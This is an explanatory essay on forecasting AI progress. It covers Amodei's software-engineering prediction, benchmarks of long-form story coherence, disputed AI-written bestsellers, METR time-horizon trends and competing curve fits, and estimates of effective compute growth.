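In January 2026, Amodei said that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. This was a forecast rather than a measured result, and his company sells AI for programming. The claim also needs a definition. One possibility is that by January 2027, the end of his range, agents complete more than half of all software engineering work at a leading AI company without human intervention, measured in the hours the work would take people.

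The earlier claim about 90% of code is the one to compare it with, and that was late even for Anthropic. Todd's rule multiplies the predicted time by one to three, so twelve months becomes twelve to thirty-six, or January 2027 to January 2029. The rule comes from a small, lucky sample, so it would be rash to put nearly all the probability inside that range. A reasonable split is 15% for on time or early, 55% for late but within the range, and 30% for later or never. If the 55% is spread evenly on a log scale, the median is 24 months, in January 2028.

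By December 2026, the forecaster can nearly rule out the original deadline, because in October OpenAI's agents still finished fewer than half of even the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Removing the earliest 15% of the forecast's probability and scaling up the rest to total 100% moves the median to May 2028.

| AI does most software engineering at a leading AI company | From the stretched deadline alone | After ruling out January 2027 |
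|---|---|---|
| By January 2027 | 15% | About 0% |
| By January 2028 | 50% | 41% |
| By January 2029 | 70% | 65% |
| Later or never | 30% | 35% |

For the software industry as a whole, the dates should be later, since Anthropic's teams were far ahead of everyone else in 2025. But OpenAI's workplace figures are a reason to move the dates earlier for a leading company. OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% in seven months, and if the odds of success keep growing at that pace, the rate will pass 50% around February 2027. How far that should move the median depends on how much of software engineering consists of tasks that take a day or less.

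## Using long-form writing as evidence

Forecasters can judge how well a model writes without relying on its developer's claims, because anyone can ask for a long text and read it. If a model produces a coherent 60-page market report, that may be evidence that AI can do long, complicated work in general. The strength of that evidence depends on what "coherent" means and how the model produced the report.

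### Fluency, local consistency and coherence

A text is fluent if its sentences are grammatical and read naturally. It is locally consistent if neighbouring passages agree with each other. It is coherent only if its facts, argument and plan stay consistent from beginning to end. A market report could be fluent and locally consistent but still incoherent if it puts sales growth at 12% on page 4, then on page 52 recommends closing a factory because sales have fallen.

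In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between the conflicting passages in such contradictions. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, checks each story for 19 kinds of error and must quote the passages that conflict. Confusions of perspective, such as a first-person narrator becoming "she", were on average 5% of the story's length from the passage they contradicted, or about 400 words in a 9,000-word story. For contradictions about geography, the average distance was 31%, or about 2,800 words. A model that keeps track of only the current page can therefore avoid most confusions of perspective but will still make errors about geography.

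A text can also be incoherent without contradicting itself. For example, a novel could begin with a woman's search for her brother, then abandon it for hundreds of pages without making a factual error. ConStory-Bench covers some of this by counting abandoned plot elements as errors, but judging whether a plot or an argument is progressing is much harder than spotting a change in a character's eye colour.

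### From paragraphs to novels

In February 2019, it was still notable for a language model to write a coherent paragraph. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 as a model that "generates coherent paragraphs of text". According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI let us generate text with an AI model*, OpenAI said that only about half of first attempts were interesting and coherent. One sample in the article includes the obvious advice that a phone with a camera is good for taking pictures.

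By late 2024, models wrote fluently but produced less text than requested. When Li and colleagues requested 8,000 to 10,000 words, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote 1,241 on average and never reached 3,000. GPT-5, from 2025, averaged 9,050. The checker found 0.09 errors per story for both models, but GPT-4o's stories were a seventh as long, so researchers count errors per 10,000 words instead.

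Wan and Chen (2026) generated stories of up to 100,000 words, the length of an ordinary novel, in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*. A story of that length cost $1.32 to generate with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

If a GPT-2 paragraph had 100 words, the length of a coherent text grew a thousandfold in seven and a half years, doubling about every nine months. Forecasters shouldn't extend this trend, because length was a good measure of ability only while models struggled to write long texts. Wan and Chen's system writes one chapter at a time, and its costs rise roughly in proportion to length, so a story of 200,000 words would mostly take more money.

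### How a model keeps a long text together

A model can use only the text that fits in its context window. GPT-2's window held 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 750 words, so by page four it had no access to page one. Leading models can now take in a whole novel, but they still miss some of what is in it. Wan and Chen had a model read entire stories and list the contradictions. It listed about 40% fewer per 10,000 words in stories of 50,000 words than in stories of 20,000, and about 40% fewer again at 100,000, because it missed more of them and not because the longer stories were more consistent.

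Training also affects how much a model can write in one go. The LongWriter project got models past 10,000 words by training them on synthetic long texts. A successor trained with reinforcement learning, LongWriter-Zero, averaged 13,393 words in Li and colleagues' test, but made six times as many errors per 10,000 words as GPT-5. Wan and Chen doubt that this approach can be taken much further, because good novel-length training texts are scarce and the compute needed for training rises with the square of the length. Models that write everything in one go are also bad at hitting a requested length. When asked for 10,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 20% of the target on 21% of first attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 74%. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) presents a benchmark for this problem, with requests ranging from 5 to 500 chapters.

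Most systems therefore write chapter by chapter from an outline. The outline fixes the overall structure but can't include details that the model invents while writing. If the model gives the detective a bad knee in chapter 3, it may still have the detective sprint in chapter 12, because the outline doesn't mention the injury. One remedy is a running summary that the model rewrites after every chapter, but a rewrite may omit the injury or move it from the left knee to the right.

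Wan and Chen's agent keeps structured notes instead. It records each character's current situation, past events that could matter later, and anything the story has set up but not yet resolved, such as an unexplained clue. After each chapter, it updates the entries that are out of date. It can also search or reread earlier chapters and correct mistakes in them.

Wan and Chen tested which parts of the system helped by removing them one at a time and having DeepSeek-V4-Flash write stories of 20,000 words. The full system left 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words. Without the notes there were 9.4, even though the agent consulted earlier chapters 53 times per story instead of 31. Without the ability to look back there were 9.8, and with only a running summary there were 10.9. The model was the same each time, so a forecaster who compares a 2024 model working alone with a 2026 agent is measuring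 improvements in the software around the model as well as in the model itself.

### What the newest tests measured

Older tests, such as WritingBench and the long-form test from EQ-Bench, grade writing as a whole. Tests that count contradictions mostly stop at around 10,000 words. *ConWriter* (2026), for example, covers 20 stories at minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. Wan and Chen tested much longer stories, using 100 prompts, or 50 for the longest stories, and had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judge them. To keep the judge from missing more errors in longer texts, they told it to report only contradictions that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words, using all the earlier text as evidence.

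| Contradictions per 10,000 words | 10,000-word story | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, structured notes | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, running summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, structured notes | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

With structured notes, stories of 100,000 words had no more contradictions per page than stories of 20,000 words. The fall in the rate between 50,000 and 100,000 words is less certain, because the longest stories used only half of the prompts. The judge may also have missed more contradictions in the longest stories, although Wan and Chen tested this by planting explicit contradictions and found no drop in detection.

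They also had the judge rate writing quality from 1 to 10, using WritingBench's criteria. All 16 averages fell between 8.9 and 9.3, while the rate of contradictions varied almost twofold. The ratings barely reflect contradictions, and they are too close to the maximum to be much use for a forecast to 2036.

The contradiction counts have a different weakness because they depend heavily on the judge. Li and colleagues' judge found 0.113 errors per 10,000 words in GPT-5's stories. By the same counting rule, Wan and Chen's judge found 5.4 in stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in one go, 48 times as many. The prompts and models differ somewhat, but most of that gap presumably comes from the judge, so the two results shouldn't be plotted on one trend line.

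Neither test shows how AI compares with human novelists, because Wan and Chen did not run their judge on published novels. Seven contradictions per 10,000 words could be far worse than a typical novelist's rate or about the same. Some of these contradictions may not be mistakes, because a judge can misclassify a surprise ending as an inconsistency.

Li and colleagues compared their checker with people at finding errors. They planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The checker found 55% of them, and two professional web novelists found 17%. But the novelists earned $1 per story and finished all 200 in two days. If the stories were about 5,400 words long, the average for the model that wrote them, reading all 200 once at 250 words a minute would take 72 hours. The 17% is probably a fair estimate of what a hurried reader would notice, but a poor estimate of what a careful editor would find.

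### Do small errors add up?

There is a simple argument that AI should fail at long texts. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake in each sentence, and nobody corrects any. A text of 5,000 sentences, roughly a 75,000-word novel, then has a 0.999^5000, or 0.7%, chance of containing no mistakes. Revision greatly increases that chance.

| Share of slips that revision catches | Average number left in 5,000 sentences | Chance of a clean text |
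|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.7% |
| 55% | 2.25 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% |

Li and colleagues' checker found 55% of planted errors. If each round of checking caught 55% of the remaining errors, six rounds would catch 99%. But a model that misses an error once will probably miss it again.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that slips are independent and equally likely in every sentence. Li and colleagues found that contradictions cluster around the middle of stories and that factual errors tend to occur alongside errors of characterisation. One mistake can also cause others, as when a wrong date in an agent's notes causes errors in later chapters.

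Clustering makes clean texts more common than the formula implies. If half of all novels had a slip rate of 0.02% per sentence and the other half 0.18%, the average would still be 0.1%, but 18% of novels would be clean instead of 0.7%. Length makes clean texts rarer than the formula implies, because a sentence near the end has more earlier facts to contradict. When given a running summary, both of Wan and Chen's models made more contradictions per page in longer stories.

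The argument's bigger flaw is that it counts a novel as a success only if it has no errors. At 15 words per sentence, 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words is about one in every 90 sentences, ten times the rate in the example. A novel of 5,000 sentences would contain about 54 of them, so the argument is right that these systems won't produce a flawless novel. But a reader can enjoy a novel in which a minor character's car changes colour. In a mathematical proof, one false step can invalidate everything after it, though a program can find the mistake. A forecaster therefore can't infer much about other long work from the error rate of AI-written novels without also knowing how much damage each error does there and how easily someone can catch it.

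### The bestseller forecast

Several surveys of AI researchers have included a long-form writing milestone, an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller. In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2059. In 2019, a similar group put the date at 2034, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's a Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues put it slightly before 2030, which is about thirty years earlier than the 2016 forecast.

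This prediction may already have come true. *Daggermouth*, a romance by H. M. Wolfe that began as a self-published e-book, spent months on *USA Today*'s bestseller list and won a seven-figure deal from Simon & Schuster, according to an Atlantic article that Annabaa republished in Arabic as *أول رواية مكتوبة بالذكاء الاصطناعي تدخل قوائم الأكثر مبيعًا؟*. A detection program reportedly classified about 60% of the text as AI-generated. Wolfe denies using AI, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026) quotes The Atlantic's concession that there is no definitive proof.

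Even an admission of AI use would not settle whether the forecast was right, because the survey milestone referred to a different bestseller list and it is unclear whether a novel that is 60% AI-generated counts as one that AI "wrote". A person may have planned the plot, thrown out bad chapters and rewritten the rest.

Sales figures for many books are more informative than a dispute about one. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran a detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon. The detector classified more than a quarter of the text as AI-generated in 20% of the novels. Those novels earned 11% of the revenue, and about 3% of them reached the top 5% by early sales, compared with 6% of the novels with no detected AI text. The AI-heavy novels' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to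 about 20% by the second quarter of 2026, partly because there were many more of them.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how a text was produced. Wrongly flagging a few books would hardly change a total of almost 2,900, but wrongly flagging even one could ruin its author's career.

Sales also reflect more than coherence. The romance novelist Coral Hart has used AI to write 370 novels since 2025 and has earned "high six figures", according to a Guardian article quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). Amazon's subscription service pays Hart by the page read, so readers evidently do keep reading. But if the total is $800,000, Hart earned about $2,200 per novel. Hart also says a human is still part of the process.

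Professionals can't reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote a book either. Fourteen publishers bid for Jerry Falade's first novel, and one agreed to pay more than $2 million, before his agents withdrew their support over concerns about AI, according to The Week's *When bots write books* (2026). Falade says he used AI only for research. Either the publishers failed to recognise AI writing, or the agents mistook a person's writing for a machine's.

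### One long task or many short ones

A person who writes 250 words an hour needs 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to write a 100,000-word novel. METR's time horizon for the best models is about one working week, so novel-writing agents might seem far ahead of the trend.

Under METR's rule, a task must be a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems therefore counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one. Likewise, a report made up of 40 separate company profiles counts as 40 separate tasks, however long the report is.

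Wan and Chen's longest stories had 40 chapters. Writing one falls somewhere between doing 40 separate ten-hour tasks and working continuously for 400 hours. The chapters weren't independent, since removing the notes or the ability to look back led to more contradictions. But the agent wrote each chapter from an outline, a set of notes and whatever it chose to look up, which makes the job much easier to divide than continuous work.

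The agent also never had to change its plan, because Wan and Chen fixed the outline before the first chapter. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that nobody could have listed at the start. A research report can also require replanning, if a surprising result in the second week changes the work for the third. An agent that handles such surprises well is better evidence of a long time horizon than one that follows a set outline, even if its report is only ten pages long.

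### How far to update

The most important question for a forecast is whether progress is spreading from verifiable tasks to judgement tasks. Long-form writing seems relevant because no program can check whether a novel is good. If models have improved at long-form writing, they may also improve at choosing research directions or designing experiments, where they have so far done poorly in METR's tests.

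Improvements in long-form writing should be treated with caution as evidence of research ability. Models learn to write by imitating an enormous amount of human writing, but there is no comparable record of how good researchers choose their next experiment. Programs are also becoming able to check text for contradictions, and Wan and Chen report that reinforcement learning can further improve their kind of agent. Gains in consistency may therefore be another example of progress on verifiable tasks.

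Readers also tend to mistake fluency for understanding. Few people reading a long market report check its later pages against the earlier ones, and even a consistent text can be false. The Week reports that the journalist Kashmir Hill found an AI-generated biography of herself on Amazon that was full of errors. A reader who knew nothing about Hill could have found it coherent.

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to turn these considerations into a number, as with developers' claims. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 30% chance that AI will improve at judgement tasks nearly as fast as at verifiable ones. Suppose also that coherent novels had an 80% chance of appearing by now if progress spreads in this way, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Out of 100 imaginary worlds, progress spreads in 30, and 24 of those have coherent novels. So do 28 of the other 70, which makes 52 in total. Because coherent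 novels have appeared, the forecaster's estimate rises from 30% to 24 out of 52, or about 46%. If none had appeared, it would have fallen to 6 out of 48, or about 13%.

The 80% and 40% are guesses, and the result depends only on the ratio between them. A forecaster who thinks imitation explains nearly all of the progress in writing might put the ratio at 1.2, which moves 30% to 34%. Updating separately on a benchmark result, a bestseller and a novelist's income would also be a mistake, because all three largely reflect the same improvement in models' writing. Doubling the odds for each would take 30% to 77%. Anyone who already had AI novels in mind when choosing the 30% should not update on them at all.

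A test of original analysis would justify a larger update. Experts could commission long reports on unanswered questions, some from an AI working alone and some from human professionals. Judges who didn't know who wrote each report would rate the arguments, and a year later someone would check which conclusions had held up. If the AI were five times as likely to succeed in a world where progress spreads as in one where it doesn't, its success would raise the 30% probability to 68%.

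## Fitting the trend and extending it

METR's measurements supply a current time horizon and a doubling time. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its value at a later date t is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d)

where h₀ is the horizon at the starting date t₀ and d is the doubling time. The exponent is the number of doublings that fit between the two dates.

The best models' 50% horizon is now about 40 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. Reaching a one-year horizon would therefore take a 50-fold increase, or log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, that would take about 20 months. The table also shows the results for the 4.3-month doubling time that METR measured for models since 2023, and for its original estimate of 7 months.

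| Starting from 40 hours in December 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon reaches a working year (2,000 hours) | August 2028 (20 months) | December 2028 (24 months) | March 2030 (40 months) |
| Horizon reaches a 40-year career (80,000 hours) | March 2030 | November 2030 | April 2033 |
| Horizon in December 2036 | 216 million working years | 5 million working years | 2,900 working years |

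The dates in the first row are within 20 months of each other, while the horizons in the last row differ by a factor of about 75,000. Uncertainty within a single estimate has the same effect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the 4.3-month figure. At those limits, the horizon reaches a working year after 20 or 30 months, but by December 2036 the horizons differ by a factor of about 2,800. Even an error of 10%, which is more than ErnestScribbler found in any reanalysis of the human times, becomes an eightfold error over ten years at the latest rate. A forecaster who uses this formula should therefore forecast when the horizon will reach a given length rather than how long it will be in a given year.

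### Tasks longer than a career

The figures in the last row don't describe any task. Nobody can time a person on a job that takes 2,900 working years, and it's hard to see how an expert could estimate the length of one. Work on that scale exists only as the output of an organisation, such as 2,900 people working for a year. The fastest rate gives 216 million working years, which is more than everyone employed in the United States works in a year.

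The problem starts well before 2036. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that human work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. An hour of debugging can't usefully be split among several people, but a month-long project can be, and a project of several years nearly always should be. Cotra suspects that most software projects of many person-months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. A mathematician's year-long struggle with one conjecture may be a rare example of a true year-long task.

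If the strongest form of that is right, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and good records would make it unnecessary for any agent to understand the whole project. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. But it may work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, since agents are cheap and can document their work in far more detail than people have patience for. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring long tasks by how many days or months a large team would need, so that divisible work wouldn't count as long.

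The formula is useful for roughly the next two to four years. It gives an absurd figure for 2036, so before then either growth must slow or the measure must stop being meaningful, and the formula doesn't show which. A forecast for the 2030s needs a different target, such as whether a group of agents can run a research programme.

### Three curves through one point

The growth rate may also change. In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In S-shaped growth, which statisticians often model with a sigmoid or logistic curve, the quantity first grows almost exponentially, then roughly in a straight line, and finally levels off at a ceiling.

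All three curves in the next table start at 40 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In the second column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In the third, the ceiling is 400 hours. The 10% and 400-hour figures are invented.

| | Exponential | Faster than exponential | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| December 2027 | 403 hours | 576 hours | 211 hours |
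| December 2028 | 4,064 hours | 55,000 hours | 367 hours |
| December 2029 | 41,000 hours | No finite value | 397 hours |

The faster curve has no value for the last date because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 36 months in total, so the formula gives an infinite horizon in December 2029. Nothing real can follow such a curve to the end, but the curve can still be the best description of the years before.

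After one year, the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 2.7. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12. Progress could therefore follow any of these curves for a year or more without a forecaster being able to tell which one from the horizons alone.

METR gives two reasons for not fitting an S-shaped curve. It has seen no sign of growth slowing, and when the data cover only the early part of the curve, small changes in them produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The arithmetic supports the second reason. On a logistic curve, the percentage shortfall from exponential growth equals the share of the ceiling already reached. At a horizon of 40 hours, the shortfall would be 10% with a ceiling of 400 hours and 1% with a ceiling of 4,000 hours, and METR's measurements are far too imprecise to distinguish the two. For the same reason,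 the absence of visible slowing is weak evidence against a ceiling only ten times higher than today's horizon.

### The argument for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of the 15 models that had led the field between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that the turning point of such a curve, after which growth slows in absolute terms, was far in the future. The paper's fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

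They also proposed a reason for the shape. In their second model, a system's horizon is the product of two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part represents what pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning contribute. The reasoning part represents what training models to work through a chain of thought contributes, and is zero for models without such training. Each part follows its own sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their importance. The fit put the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for the base part and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning part. This would explain why growth looked smooth, since reasoning training became the main source of gains just as gains from the older methods were slowing. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

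Ge and colleagues prove a more general version for any number of technologies whose effects multiply and which mature one after another. With four technologies, growth starts at four times the rate of one alone. The rate falls by about a quarter of its initial value as each technology matures, and growth stops after the last. Exponential growth can then continue only if new breakthroughs keep arriving. There have been several in the past decade, but that doesn't guarantee that another will arrive in time.

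The statistical evidence for the plateau is much weaker than the argument for it. Ge and colleagues compare the curves by mean squared error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoid | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

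Ge and colleagues fitted the single sigmoid by minimising this same error, whereas METR minimises errors on a logarithmic scale. Because the error is measured in minutes and squared, the newest models dominate the result. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 20% adds about 1,200 to the total before averaging, while missing GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by 100% adds only 29. The curve in the last row becomes METR's exponential when its reasoning part is set close to zero, so it should be able to do at least as well. Its error was eight times as large because Ge and colleagues had fitted it to the results on individual tasks and not to the horizons. The table therefore mostly reflects what each fit minimised. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

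METR's straight line had an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. An R² that high shows strong growth, but it doesn't establish that the rate was constant. If a horizon grew steadily for five years and then 75% faster, on the logarithmic scale, for two more, a single straight line through all seven years would still have an R² of about 0.99.

Data since then have contradicted the predicted plateau. A sigmoid's turning point is at half its ceiling, and the single sigmoid's was in June 2025. METR's estimates on either side of that month were 94 minutes for o3 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, so the ceiling must be between about three and four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and even the low end of its interval was above that range. The two-part model stayed consistent with the data for longer. It departs from METR's line in July 2026, when a seven-month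 doubling time from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of about six hours. Both parts had passed their turning points by then, so each could at most double again and the horizon could at most quadruple. That puts the ceiling under 24 hours, but the best models now have horizons of about 40 hours.

The evidence from inside Anthropic also shows no sign of a slowdown after June 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. This finding covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

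METR's original trend also missed, but its forecast was too low. Seven-month doublings from the same starting point give less than 10 hours for November 2026, a quarter of what METR found. Changes in the task suite could explain part of that gap, but hardly all of it. Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. They were right that the forecasts were fragile, but the turning points they estimated were wrong.

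### Testing a trend on the past

Forecasters can backtest a method instead of waiting to see whether its forecasts come true. They choose a past date, fit the curve only to data up to that date, and compare its predictions with what happened afterward. This is a harder test than measuring how closely a curve matches the data it was fitted to, which is the only test Ge and colleagues could offer.

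Ho and colleagues backtested their capability index by fitting a straight line to the best models up to the start of September 2024 and extending it by a year. They deliberately picked an unfavourable date, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Even without any information about this change, the most important of the period, the extended line ran only slightly below the real results.

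That is encouraging, but it is one test over one year. A better test is now possible because Ho and colleagues also published a forecast in late 2025. They extended their trend of 0.55 units a year and expected about 4.4 units by October 2028. Their trend and their formula for converting units to time horizons imply a horizon of about 47 hours in December 2026, close to the roughly 40 hours that METR found. The same formula converts 4.4 units to about 1,900 hours, almost a working year, although they reported the 2028 result as 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. A working year in late 2028 also matches the 4.3-month column in the first table.

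Nobody can backtest a ten-year forecast of time horizons, because METR's series begins with GPT-2 in 2019. Even a test that used the whole series would cover less than eight years and start from a single model. A forecast that extends the trend to 2036 therefore covers a longer period than any backtest can.

### Has progress sped up?

In April 2026, Epoch AI used repeated backtests to find out whether AI progress had accelerated. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, and included a pair of independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.

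Each backtest started with the first few models. Epoch fitted all eight curves to them, predicted the later results, then added the next model and repeated. It ranked the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. To test each ranking, it also left out individual data points and checked whether a different curve came first. For METR's data, it fitted the curves to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

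| Measure | What it draws on | First backtest from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Faster |
| METR's 50% time horizon, version 1.1 | Software tasks | January 2024 | Faster |
| Combined mathematics index | FrontierMath, competition problems and other tests | September 2024 | Faster |
| WeirdML V2 index | Machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools | January 2025 | No change |

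On the three measures where progress sped up, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests this is because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

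A long forecast depends heavily on which kind of acceleration this was. The two-line fit implies that progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been exponential at a faster rate since, whereas a curve that keeps bending upwards implies that doubling times will keep shrinking. Epoch found that several such curves did nearly as well and could not pin down a growth rate. The exponential and the faster curve in the earlier table differ 14-fold after two years, but tests of forecasts six months ahead can barely distinguish them. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is no shorter than the 89 days it had found for models since 2024, which favours a single speed-up. Its finding of faster progress at Anthropic favours continuing acceleration.

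The size of the change is uncertain as well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress sped up by 90% on the capability index from April 2024, but by only 40% on METR's horizons from October 2024. Ho and colleagues found a similar break in the index, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In simulated data, their detector caught a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when there was no acceleration. An alarm from one index is therefore a good reason to check other measures, but it is weak evidence for halving the doubling time in a forecast.

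### A forecast overtaken in seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that any model would reach on METR's tasks by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra set a higher median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

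Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

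The starting point was about right, so nearly all of the error came from the doubling time. Extending the trend 13 months from 4.9 hours gives very different results under METR's three estimates of the doubling time.

| Models used to estimate the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 40 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 106 hours |

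Cotra's January median was close to the first row, and the March guess was close to the last. METR's November estimate was about 40 hours, so the middle row is the closest so far. Cotra's 80th percentile in January was also 40 hours, which in effect gave only a 20% chance that the trend since 2023 would continue or speed up. Unless there is a large jump in December, the March guess will have been too high by more than the January median was too low. The estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon was very uncertain, and forecasters usually overcorrect when they treat one surprisingly high point as typical of what will follow.

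Short-term forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, as developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later. ryan_greenblatt estimated that horizons doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. METR's later estimate for the whole period since 2024, on the same version of its suite, was 109 days, shorter than either. So few leading models are released each year that one or two can change the estimate considerably.

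A long window averages out that noise but includes years when developers used different methods. A short window reflects current methods, but a forecaster who uses one may mistake a lucky release for a trend. In January 2026, a forecaster could have given each of the three rates a one-third chance, for a median of 40 hours and a range of 20 to 106 hours. By the end of 2036, the fastest and slowest of those rates would give horizons that differ by a factor of more than 20 million, so forecasters must base the growth rate for the later years on something other than the chart.

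## Checking whether the causes of progress can continue

How fast AI improves in the 2030s will depend on how long the causes of progress can continue. Companies improve AI by buying more chips and electricity, gathering more training data, writing more tasks for reinforcement learning, and finding better algorithms. All of these have limits, and some of those limits are much closer than others.

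### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute, so they can substitute for extra chips. Forecasters multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations. A year later it uses four times as much compute, and its new algorithms need only a sixth as much for the same result. The new model takes 4 × 10^25 operations, but the old algorithms would have needed 24 × 10^25 to match it, so effective compute has grown 24-fold. If the company had not increased its compute, effective compute would still have grown sixfold.

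Sixfold a year is the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, who derived it from their capability index. They assume that

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its algorithms. To find k, they needed models that differed in compute but shared the same algorithms and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models met that condition, with four models in each, and gave an average k of 0.168. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 0.12 units of capability. Ho and colleagues then calculated b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much.

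The estimate is very uncertain because k differs across the three model families. Llama 2 implies a 4-fold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 a 20-fold one, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

With the central values, the formula shows how much progress would slow if compute grew more slowly and algorithms kept improving as before.

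| Yearly growth in training compute | Gain from compute | Gain from algorithms | Total gain | Share of the recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 100% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 85% |
| 1.5-fold | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 69% |
| None | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 56% |

If training compute stopped growing, progress would therefore slow by a little under half. But Ho and colleagues estimate that the yearly gain at fixed compute is between 0.1 and 0.5 units, so progress could slow to a fifth of its recent pace or hardly slow at all.

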